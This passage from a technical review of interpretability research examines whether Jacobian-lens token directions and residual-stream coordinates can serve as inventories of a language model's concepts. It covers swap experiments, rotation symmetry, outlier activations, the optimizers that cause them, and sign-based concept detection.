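The share of the variance a direction carries is a poor guide to its importance here. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction the averaged Jacobian favours can carry almost none or almost all of the variance. The 10% figure measures the named directions' share of the variance, and only experiments can show what those directions do.

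*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a count of 25 vectors may overstate the number of concepts, because several tokens can describe facets of one thing. An experiment with word lists supports this. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the middle layers together had only about six of the words read so far near the top of the J-lens ranking at any comma, and a single layer had only one or two. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared near the top after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The word "shark" alone brought up "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

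Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the vectors of its members. If so, "ocean" may score highly because it is one of many tokens that together express "sea animals", even if the model is not representing an ocean.

### What the named directions do

Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions by measuring how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then swapping the two amounts and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, after the model had chosen a sport without writing it, swapping "Soccer" and "Rugby" made it name rugby.

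This shows that J-lens vectors can control what the model says, as one would expect from their definition. It is harder to show that they are special, since other directions for the same concept might work equally well. The researchers therefore built concept vectors without the J-lens. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

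| What the researchers exchanged | Trials with the new item in the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

The comparison favours the J-space part in one respect. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space part has only 6 or 7% of the variance, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the scaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The table therefore compares directions, and the two parts' effects may be closer at their natural strengths. But size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a related experiment, the researchers added a concept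 to the model's activations and the model had to report it. The remainder rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

Naming a sport is still a task about words, so a better test of whether these directions represent concepts is whether the model reasons with them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", Sonnet 4.5 first has to identify the spider. Exchanging the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in the middle layers changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, exchanges like this produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

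Exchanging the animal takes effect earlier than exchanging the answer, by a median of about 17% of the layers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. This is evidence against the possibility that exchanging the animals changes the answer only because the "spider" vector contains some "8".

The remainder had more effect in this setting than with sports. Averaging activations over many prompts that imply the same hidden step, such as China, gave a vector for that step. Swapping the J-space parts of two such vectors changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 28%, or 6% when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed. The remainder evidently contains usable information about the hidden step, and the model seems to convert that information into the token-named form before reasoning with it.

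A unit should also be reusable. The researchers swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them don't match the vectors of the number tokens.

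### What the model does without them

Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a question about a Spanish passage. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held over eight passages. "Spanish" ranked high in the J-lens at similar rates in all these tasks, so its presence alone doesn't show that the model is using it.

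A model can track line length without relying on directions named by number tokens. To continue text with fixed-width lines, it must keep count of the characters it has written. When Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens ranking, and replacing the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. The model must hold the count in another form, which earlier work describes as a curve. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. It also changed the answer from F to S when the model was asked for the number's first letter.

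Grammar seems to work the same way. A past-tense sentence raised the reading of a tense probe by about six standard deviations, even with the J-space part of the probe removed. The token "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking, but the model's predictions still fit the tense. The token rose in the ranking only when the question required naming the tense.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, but spared tokens that the model was about to say to avoid blocking the answer itself. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text barely changed, while accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the strongest version. Performance also fell sharply on translation, summarisation and free-form trivia questions. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't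 involve the J-space, which fits the multiple-choice results better than the trivia results.

These experiments support the claim that, in the middle layers of Claude models, tokens in the vocabulary identify directions that the model uses to report, to infer, and to supply one concept to several computations. Nobody had to choose the concepts in advance or label examples of them. The next MLP block also amplifies these directions, the J-lens vectors, up to ten times as much as random directions, whereas it amplifies the output directions of single neurons about as much as random ones.

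Gurnee and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format already aligned with the vocabulary needs less translation. But the claim covers only part of what the model represents, and even there the token may not be quite the right label.

### Concepts that have no token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for words that Claude's tokenizer splits, such as "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". The closest available vectors are those for "black" and "phot". A concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two entries that the reader has to join. The same problem arises when the lens is used on other models. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which applies it to open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, represents each named entity by the first tokens of its main words.

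If the model's own directions were tied to tokens, words of several tokens might have no comparable direction. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a different method, the *template lens*. For about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would naturally come. They averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages, subtracted the average for all words, and corrected for the directions in which activations generally vary most. This gives a direction for "about to say this word", regardless of how many tokens the word has.

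On prompts whose hidden step was a word of one to four tokens, the J-lens performed much worse on longer words, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. Swapping the template lens's vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for a composer, but swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not. The template lens also has faults, such as tending to jump to the final answer in early layers. Still, the result suggests that whether a word is one token or more makes a difference for the J-lens but not for the model, which fits the evidence that early layers join the pieces of a word. The directions seem to correspond to words or concepts, some of which happen to be single tokens.

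Many other distinctions have no word of any length. Gurnee and colleagues took the latents of sparse autoencoders, trained separately on the same activations, and measured how sharply the J-lens ranking for each latent's direction concentrates on a few tokens. After they excluded latents that merely trigger the next token, the share that counted as inside the J-space peaked at about 15%. The latents outside it included ones for the loop variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers in academic papers. The researchers warn that the latents divide the model's representations imperfectly, so the exact percentage means little. But a list restricted to the vocabulary would still omit a great deal that the model represents.

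The list also doesn't show how its entries combine. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all rank high without the lens showing that the spider has eight legs. In roughly the first third of the layers, the rankings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts that the model could name, or whether the averaged Jacobian is too crude to find them so far from the output.

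Within the readable layers, vectors named by the same token can also have different effects at different depths. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the early "France" vector left the model able to name France when told to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name another country. Removing the late vector made it less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

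### English words or shared concepts

Most of the names in these experiments are English, which could be due to the model or to its vocabulary. Ostrow and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this question that predates the J-lens. In it, Wendler and colleagues decoded the middle layers of multilingual models and found that the models pass through an English-like stage before producing the target language.

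Gurnee and colleagues tested the causal role of that stage on one prompt. They asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the English tokens "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" ranked high alongside 大. When they swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

The exchange would have the same effect whether the model finds the answer in English and then translates it or the direction stands for bigness in general. The researchers write that the model "thinks in English" in some sense, but the J-lens can only label a direction with a token, so even a concept shared by all languages would get its label from the closest words. In a model trained mostly on English, those are likely to be English words. Tokenizers also split the words of other languages more often, and a split word has no J-lens vector,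 so it can't be the label.

Other results fit a concept shared across languages better than an English word. One of the SAE latents that lie firmly in the J-space has "limits", "Limit" and "lím" among its top tokens, so its labels come from more than one language. It also responds to phrases like "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", which contain no form of the word. The concept heads that carried "child" from one pair of languages into another fit a shared concept too, though an English word could in principle have carried it as well. The simplest explanation is that languages share a representation that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. If so, "big" is a useful label for the direction, but the unit is not the English token.

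### Could the lens have found anything else?

The J-lens ranks the vocabulary for any direction it is given, even a random one. It therefore describes the model's activations in tokens by design, which is not evidence that the model's units are tokens. But directions chosen for their average effect on the output also carry unspoken steps in the model's reasoning, such as "spider", and swapping these directions redirects the reasoning. The design did not guarantee either result, as number words show.

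Another limitation of the swap experiments is that they compare the J-lens vectors with the remainder of a concept vector, which is what is left after removing the best token directions. The remainder isn't a proposal about what the units are, so a fairer test would compare the J-lens vectors with another set of directions, such as SAE latents. Gurnee and colleagues did this on one measure. They found that in the first of the middle layers, the MLP blocks amplified the latents most aligned with the J-space even more than the J-lens vectors. They take this as a sign that those latents may be closer to the directions the model uses, because a latent doesn't have to match a single token.

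Averaging introduces another bias, which Ostrow and colleagues analyse mathematically. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

size of J_ℓ v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect of a push along v on the final vectors. The second, ρ_τ, is the fraction of the effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and the third, ρ_c, is the fraction that remains after averaging over different texts. If a direction raises some final coordinate by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, a is 1 but ρ_c is 0, so the lens does not show the direction even though the model uses it in every text.

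The lens therefore picks up directions with a steady effect, such as the topic of a document, more readily than those whose effect changes from word to word, such as parts of speech. It would tend to miss grammar and bookkeeping even if the model treated them no differently, so the finding that they lie mostly outside the J-space may reflect the method. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed their predictions only on an idealised predictor and on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Gurnee and colleagues also report that a version of the lens without later positions recovers hidden steps about as well as the standard one, so averaging over positions may matter less in practice than the theory suggests, though that version still averages over texts.

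Other researchers have tried to reduce what is lost by averaging. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's strength comes from a small share of position pairs, and proposes using only those pairs. If these methods rank different tokens first, the list of active concepts depends partly on the choice of method.

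The basic findings seem to extend beyond Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on an open-weight model for the commentary that also contains the remarks by Dehaene and colleagues.

But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the J-space played no part in whether a model accepted a certificate presented as evidence. Exchanging the full activation at the certificate lowered the acceptance rate from 46.7% to zero. Exchanging only the J-space part left it between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether that part consisted of 5 J-lens vectors or 200. Exchanging only the remainder also lowered the rate to zero.

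One could answer that accepting the certificate is an automatic process, like continuing a text in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. Any exception would then count as automatic, so no experiment of this kind could be evidence against the claim that flexible reasoning depends on token-named directions. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which computations will use the J-space.

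## Whether the coordinates of the residual stream mean anything

The dimensions of the residual stream are the second candidate for an inventory of concepts. A direction such as "spider" can run across many of them at once. Like the vocabulary, the dimensions form a complete list that is the same for every researcher, and each has an exact value at every position in a text. But a mathematical argument seems to rule them out before anyone looks at those values.

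### The rotation argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Every part of the model reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, and these matrices can mix the coordinates in any way.
2. One can therefore rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices to match, and the model will compute the same function as before.
3. An inventory of a model's concepts should survive a change that leaves the function the same.
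4. What a single coordinate responds to does not survive a rotation.

If all four premises are true, individual coordinates are not the units of concepts. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) state the first two premises in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and draw the weaker conclusion that there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to have any particular meaning.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the adjustment in premise 2 for two successive matrices. If R is the rotation and Rᵀ its reverse, each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW, and each matrix V that reads from it becomes VRᵀ. Their product, VRᵀRW, still equals VW.

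A 45-degree rotation of the two-dimensional vectors for "dogs" and "jump" from the start of the report changes each vector's coordinates from (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | (2.0, −0.3) | (1.63, 1.20) |
| "jump" | (0.6, 1.8) | (−0.85, 1.70) |
| "dogs jump" | (2.6, 1.5) | (0.78, 2.90) |
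| Direction that isolates "dogs" | (1.8, −0.6) | (1.70, 0.85) |
| Inner product of "dogs" and "jump" | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Inner product of the isolating direction and "dogs jump" | 3.78 | 3.78 |

Before the rotation, a researcher might label dimension 2 "jump", since its value is high for "jump" and slightly negative for "dogs". After the rotation, its value is high for both words, so the label no longer fits. A layer that detects dogs still gets 3.78, because the direction it reads along has rotated too. The rotation also changes patterns across many coordinates, such as which of them are positive.

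The argument would also apply to a model with 768 dimensions and only two concepts, so it does not depend on a shortage of dimensions.

### What normalization does to the symmetry

Premise 1 leaves out a step. Before an attention or MLP block reads the vector, the model normalizes it. Llama models do this with RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The divisor depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The learned gains g₁ to g_d are a problem because each acts on a single coordinate. But the gains are fixed numbers, so the next matrix could absorb them. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing models, moves the gains into the neighbouring matrices, then rotates the stream without changing the output.

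GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. In the example, the rotation changes the average for "dogs" from 0.85 to 1.41, so the subtraction has a different effect. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this step singles out the direction along which all coordinates are equal. A matrix can also subtract the average, and *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to convert LayerNorm models into equivalent RMSNorm models, which can then be rotated.

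Normalization also makes the symmetry smaller. Without it, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains, one could transform the stream with any invertible matrix. Such a matrix can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the angles between them. With normalization, only rotations and reflections are sure to preserve the function, and both preserve angles. The angle between two directions in such a model is therefore a property of the model, while the value of dimension 7 depends partly on the choice of axes.

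Elhage and colleagues checked premise 2 on a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose normalization they had simplified to a single gain and no subtraction. They multiplied every matrix that touches the residual stream by a random rotation or its reverse. This changed the model's prediction error only slightly, by much less than the error differs between models trained from different random starting points. Premises 1 and 2 therefore hold, once we account for the normalization.

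### Should an inventory survive the rotation?

Premise 3 is too strong. An enormous lookup table could in principle give the same outputs as a language model without having any internal vectors, so replacing the model with the table would leave no directions to list. The premise should cover only changes that preserve the steps of the computation as well as the outputs.

A rotation meets this condition. The rotated copy has the same attention weights and neuron activations at every layer. If dimension 7 represented the past tense in the original, the copy would handle the past tense in the same way without having such a dimension. The two models share a direction, which lies on an axis in only one of them. The argument does not apply to MLP neurons, because of their nonlinearity. They can be reordered without changing the function, but the neurons themselves stay the same.

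A defender of dimensions could accept all this and reply that concepts *need* not lie on the axes, but still might. Turning a street map on a table doesn't move the streets, so no street is inherently parallel to the edge of the paper. But if a printer always lined up the maps with the streets, the edge would be a reliable guide to the streets' direction. Training might similarly align concepts with the axes, and we can't tell whether it does from the symmetry of the architecture.

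### Trained models have special axes

Training makes some axes special. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model with 1,280 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value went above 6 or below −6 anywhere in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

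This would be unexpected if the model's features pointed in random directions, because a large feature would then contribute only about 1/√1280, or 1/36, of its size to each coordinate, and no coordinate would stand out.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so the researchers also used a measure that doesn't need one. Kurtosis indicates how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For the coordinates of one vector, with average μ, it is

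kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Kurtosis gives extreme values a lot of weight because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. If 1,000 coordinates are split evenly between 1 and −1, their kurtosis is 1, but changing one of them to 100 raises it above 800. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like such draws, so features in random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3.

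In the trained model, the activations had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation, the kurtosis of the same activations was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values are specific to the model's own axes. However, a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are ordinary, and a high kurtosis shows only that some axes differ from random directions, not that they represent anything.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. LayerNorm treats the axes specially, but replacing it with a simplified normalization that treats all directions alike left the outliers as large as before or slightly larger. They also tested whether rounding errors could be the cause, since computers store the coordinates with limited precision. For this they trained two models that rotate the vector whenever a layer reads or writes it. One used the same random rotation everywhere, and the other used a different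 one each time.

Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with a single shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared along the axes that the layers used for their calculations. They almost disappeared in the model with a different rotation for each read and write. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers compute along the same axes. More importantly for premise 3, the models learned equally well without any special axes in the stream.

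### Adam and the axes

By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with that weight. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and of its square (v), and takes the step

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Every weight therefore has its own step size, which depends on the axes.

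For example, suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent changes the weights in the same 3-to-1 ratio. On its first step, Adam divides each number by its own size, so it changes both weights equally, along (1, 1). Rotating the same model by 45 degrees before training changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. The two copies therefore differ after one step, even though they initially computed the same function and saw the same data.

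In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained equivalent copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. With Adam, the copies stopped being equivalent at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the copies would stay equivalent throughout training.

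None of this shows that Adam causes outliers in the residual stream. One test is to train the same model with another algorithm, as Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters on web text. They also designed OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step along the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam therefore still adapts its step sizes, but not along the axes in which the model stores its weights.

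All five models below used a normalization with a single gain and a modified attention function that lets a head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Training algorithm | Average kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (like Adam, but without averaging the gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
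| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two gradient descent models trained for eight times as long as the others, so they differ from the Adam model in training length as well as algorithm. The OrthoAdam model is the better comparison because it trained for as long as the Adam model and reached almost the same perplexity, yet its kurtosis was that of a normal distribution.

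*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports the same explanation by varying the constant ε in Adam's update. A large ε makes the divisor similar for all weights, so Adam behaves more like gradient descent, and the outliers shrink. Smaller learning rates also reduce them.

Adam isn't the only cause of the outliers. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave the normalization a separate gain for each coordinate, the kurtosis rose from 3 to 381, and with ordinary LayerNorm it was 188. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out LayerNorm because removing its special treatment of the axes did not remove the outliers, but their models still used Adam. If either cause is enough to produce outliers, removing only one will make little difference.

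*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) suggests how Adam preserves outliers once they exist. Training normally includes weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights by a small fraction. In the model Pythia-410m, the study measured how strongly the gradient counteracts this decay in the weights that write to the largest coordinates. The raw gradient's push was around 0.0001, against a decay of 0.01, so these weights should have shrunk. But Adam divides the gradient by √v, which enlarges small but persistent gradients, and after this division the push exceeded the decay.

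### What the large coordinates do

The most extreme values are called *massive activations*. A common definition, which McClendon and colleagues quote, requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token or at punctuation that separates pieces of text.

Massive activations are best known for their role in attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to it, so the spare weight usually goes to the first token, the only one that every position can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 medium. Massive activations help mark the sink, and according to the work that McClendon and colleagues review, they don't form in models that have explicit parameters for this purpose.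 Removing massive activations from a trained model can reduce its quality.

Massive activations therefore pass one test of whether the model uses them, but a coordinate can matter to a model without standing for a concept. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the values of these activations vary very little from one input to another. A model can't use a value that is the same for a recipe and a court judgment to distinguish between them.

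Which coordinates become massive seems to be an accident of training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest coordinates had no overlap:

| Training run | Three largest coordinates at the sink |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

In the default run, the dimensions that finished in the top three had taken those places by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The top three also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text. This is a more serious problem for dimensions as units of concepts than the differences between seeds, which would not count against dimensions if each run put the same concepts on different axes.

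Later layers also read these coordinates more weakly than their size would suggest. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found 5 to 10 massive coordinates in each of three Llama models and a Qwen3 model. They scored how weakly each matrix reads a given coordinate, on a scale where 0.5 is average and 1 means the matrix does not read it at all. In the matrices that determine what attention copies, massive coordinates scored 0.70 to 0.78, higher than nearly all other coordinates. The matrices that write to the stream showed no similar weakness at these coordinates, so layers keep adding to values that they read only weakly.

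The paper's term "read-blindness" is somewhat too strong. By the paper's formula, a score of 0.75 means the matrix still gives the coordinate a third of the average squared weight, and each score comes from the layer where the effect is greatest. But if a coordinate held a concept that later layers needed, we would expect those layers to read it at least as strongly as the other coordinates.

If a massive coordinate means anything, it is probably "this token is the sink". That distinguishes some positions from others, and the model uses it, but the meaning does not seem tied to a particular place in the text. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a text attend to one another, the fifth token became the sink instead of the first.

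Less is known about the milder outliers that occur at every position. Kaul and colleagues suspect that these are also by-products of the training algorithm, since the same dimensions stand out whatever the text. But a coordinate that is always large can still vary informatively around its usual value, and a kurtosis score would not show this. Special directions also don't have to lie on an axis. Guda, for example, uses "privileged" to describe how a model's vectors are arranged around the direction of the token it is about to predict.

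### Training without outliers, and what it costs

Outliers interfere with quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If these have to cover the range from −100 to 100, they are about 13 apart, and all values near 1 are rounded to the same level. Much of the research on removing outliers aims to make quantization easier, but it also tests whether dimensions are units of concepts, because if special axes held a model's concepts, a model without them should perform worse.

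Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without outliers. They made three changes:

- They replaced Adam with Muon for most of the weights. Muon treats the gradient of a matrix as a whole, and its steps turn with the model under a rotation.
- They gave the normalization a single gain.
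- They added a matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding, to spread out any large values that arise there.

In a comparison of models trained on 100 billion tokens, the three changes together lowered the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) from 1,819 to 0.04. The average score on ten benchmarks was 41.5 with Adam and 41.4 with the changes, while perplexity fell from 11.4 to 11.2. Training took about 2% longer. With weights and activations reduced to four bits, the new model scored 37.9 and the Adam model 26.5. The new model did not need special axes of this kind to represent the concepts these benchmarks require.

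Attention sinks remained in Park and colleagues' model, so massive activations can't be the only way to produce them. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the two as tending to occur together but not necessarily being the same.

Other attempts to remove massive activations have failed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues retrained a Llama model with matrices that could not neglect any direction, first in attention and then in the MLP blocks. The massive activations persisted, and other matrices neglected directions instead. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outliers formed again inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function. They may have one, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that a model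 can perform it by other means.

The training algorithm does not explain everything either. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that the algorithm's contribution to Park and colleagues' result has to be separated from the contribution of the changes to the architecture. Park and colleagues' own comparisons support this, since using Muon for every matrix, including the embeddings, still left an excess kurtosis of 361.

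*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest coordinate with the median in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained with different algorithms. Models trained with Muon had the smallest outliers, and those trained with Shampoo had the largest. Yet by Singh's analysis, Shampoo respects rotations just as Muon does. If an algorithm's treatment of the axes fully explained the outliers, Shampoo should not have produced the largest ones. Other sources of special axes, such as the normalization, may account for the difference.

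Small outliers didn't make these models easier to compress, either. At 1.5 billion parameters, models with the same prediction error scored 47.8 when trained with Muon, 62.5 with AdamW (a common version of Adam) and 63.9 with Shampoo after they were reduced to four bits. Vlassis and colleagues explain that rounding errors build up through the network in a way that can't be predicted from the size of the outliers in one layer.

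Adam trains worse under some rotations of a model's weights, but this doesn't require the residual stream's axes to be meaningful. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found the effect when rotating the space of all the model's weights, and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found the same for a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. These rotations mix weights from different parts of the network. The first paper reports less damage when each layer has its own rotation, and OrthoAdam, which rotates each matrix's gradients separately, did almost no harm. Adam therefore seems to benefit from keeping different parts of the network apart.

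Muon has since spread to large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with it, and notes that embeddings and output matrices are usually still trained with AdamW. Park and colleagues added their extra matrices because Adam can bring outliers back through the embeddings. Results from older models trained entirely with Adam may therefore not carry over to the newer models, but we can't safely assume that the newer models' axes are ordinary without measuring them.

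## Reading concepts from single dimensions and neurons

Outliers take up a few dozen coordinates out of a thousand or more, so the rest could still carry concepts. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) makes the best current case that they do. It ignores the size of each coordinate and records only whether it is positive or negative. It treats a concept as a set of dimensions on which the concept's tokens agree in sign.

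### Scoring a dimension by its sign

Nalagatla and colleagues feed each token of the vocabulary to the model on its own, after the usual marker for the start of a text, and record the signs at a chosen layer. They then pick 50 tokens for a concept such as "animal". For each dimension, let p be the share of animal tokens with a positive value and q the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. Their scoring rule then comes to

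score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

This is the accuracy of telling animals from other tokens by that one sign, averaged over the two groups. A useless dimension scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Every dimension with a score of at least 0.75 joins the concept's pattern, with the sign that is more typical of animals. An invented example with four dimensions:

| Dimension | Positive for animals (p) | Positive for other tokens (q) | Score | Expected sign |
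|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | + |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.775 | − |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | (left out) |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.775 | + |

A new token is scored by the fraction of dimensions in the pattern on which it has the expected sign. If "badger" is positive on dimension 1 and negative on dimensions 2 and 4, it matches on two of the three and scores 0.67. The method doesn't require training or a second network.

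The researchers tried this on 175 concepts, from animals and emotions to code constructs and grammar, in four models. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random token of the concept matches the pattern better than a random token outside the concept. The AUC was at least 0.998 in every model. All the concepts beat a chance level that the researchers set with random lists of 50 tokens.

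Some of the paper's checks make this result more convincing. On Gemma 3-4B, patterns built from 80% of a concept's tokens still reached an AUC of 0.990 on the remaining tokens. For distinguishing a concept from related ones, such as animals from foods and body parts, the AUC averaged 0.977. In untrained models, the method detected at most 11 of the 175 concepts, so the patterns come from training.

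Patterns built from isolated tokens also work in running text, with an average AUC between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the model. In Qwen3.5-4B, the word "train" matches the vehicle pattern on 93% of its dimensions when it means a vehicle, and on 45% when it doesn't. In 69% to 83% of such comparisons across the four models, the word matched the pattern better when it had the corresponding meaning. "Copper" was one of the exceptions, matching the metal pattern better in the sentence where it did not mean the metal.

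### Predicting and intervening with signs

Nalagatla and colleagues tested how much of the model's output depends on the signs by replacing every coordinate of the final vector with its sign (1 or −1) and applying the unembedding as usual. On 200 prompts per model, the token ranked first with the full vector stayed in the top five 56% to 94% of the time. When they shuffled the signs among the dimensions, that token was never in the top five.

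They also reversed the signs of a concept's dimensions while the model was running, without changing their sizes. They did this at every position, near the end of the model. This sharply lowered the scores of the concept's tokens in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and concept. In the other two, the scores fell slightly for animals in Mistral 7B and rose slightly for countries in Qwen3-32B.

| | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B |
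|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2,560 | 2,560 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Concepts above chance | 175 of 175 | 175 of 175 | 171 of 171 | 175 of 175 |
| Average score of the best single dimension | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| First choice still in the top five, signs only | 67% | 80% | 93.5% | 55.5% |
| Typical change in token scores after reversal | −19 to −24 | −10 to −14 | −5 to −7 | −5 to −9 |

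(Mistral's smaller vocabulary has single tokens for only 171 of the concepts.)

Reversing an equal number of random dimensions had a much smaller effect, as did reversing another concept's dimensions, excluding any that the two concepts share. The second control is better because dimensions that belong to a concept tend to have large values, so reversing random dimensions probably changes the vector less.

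A third control seems weak. The researchers forced the same dimensions to their expected signs, saw little change, and concluded that sign matters rather than magnitude. But they also say that these dimensions mostly have the expected signs already, so the control would have left the vector almost unchanged.

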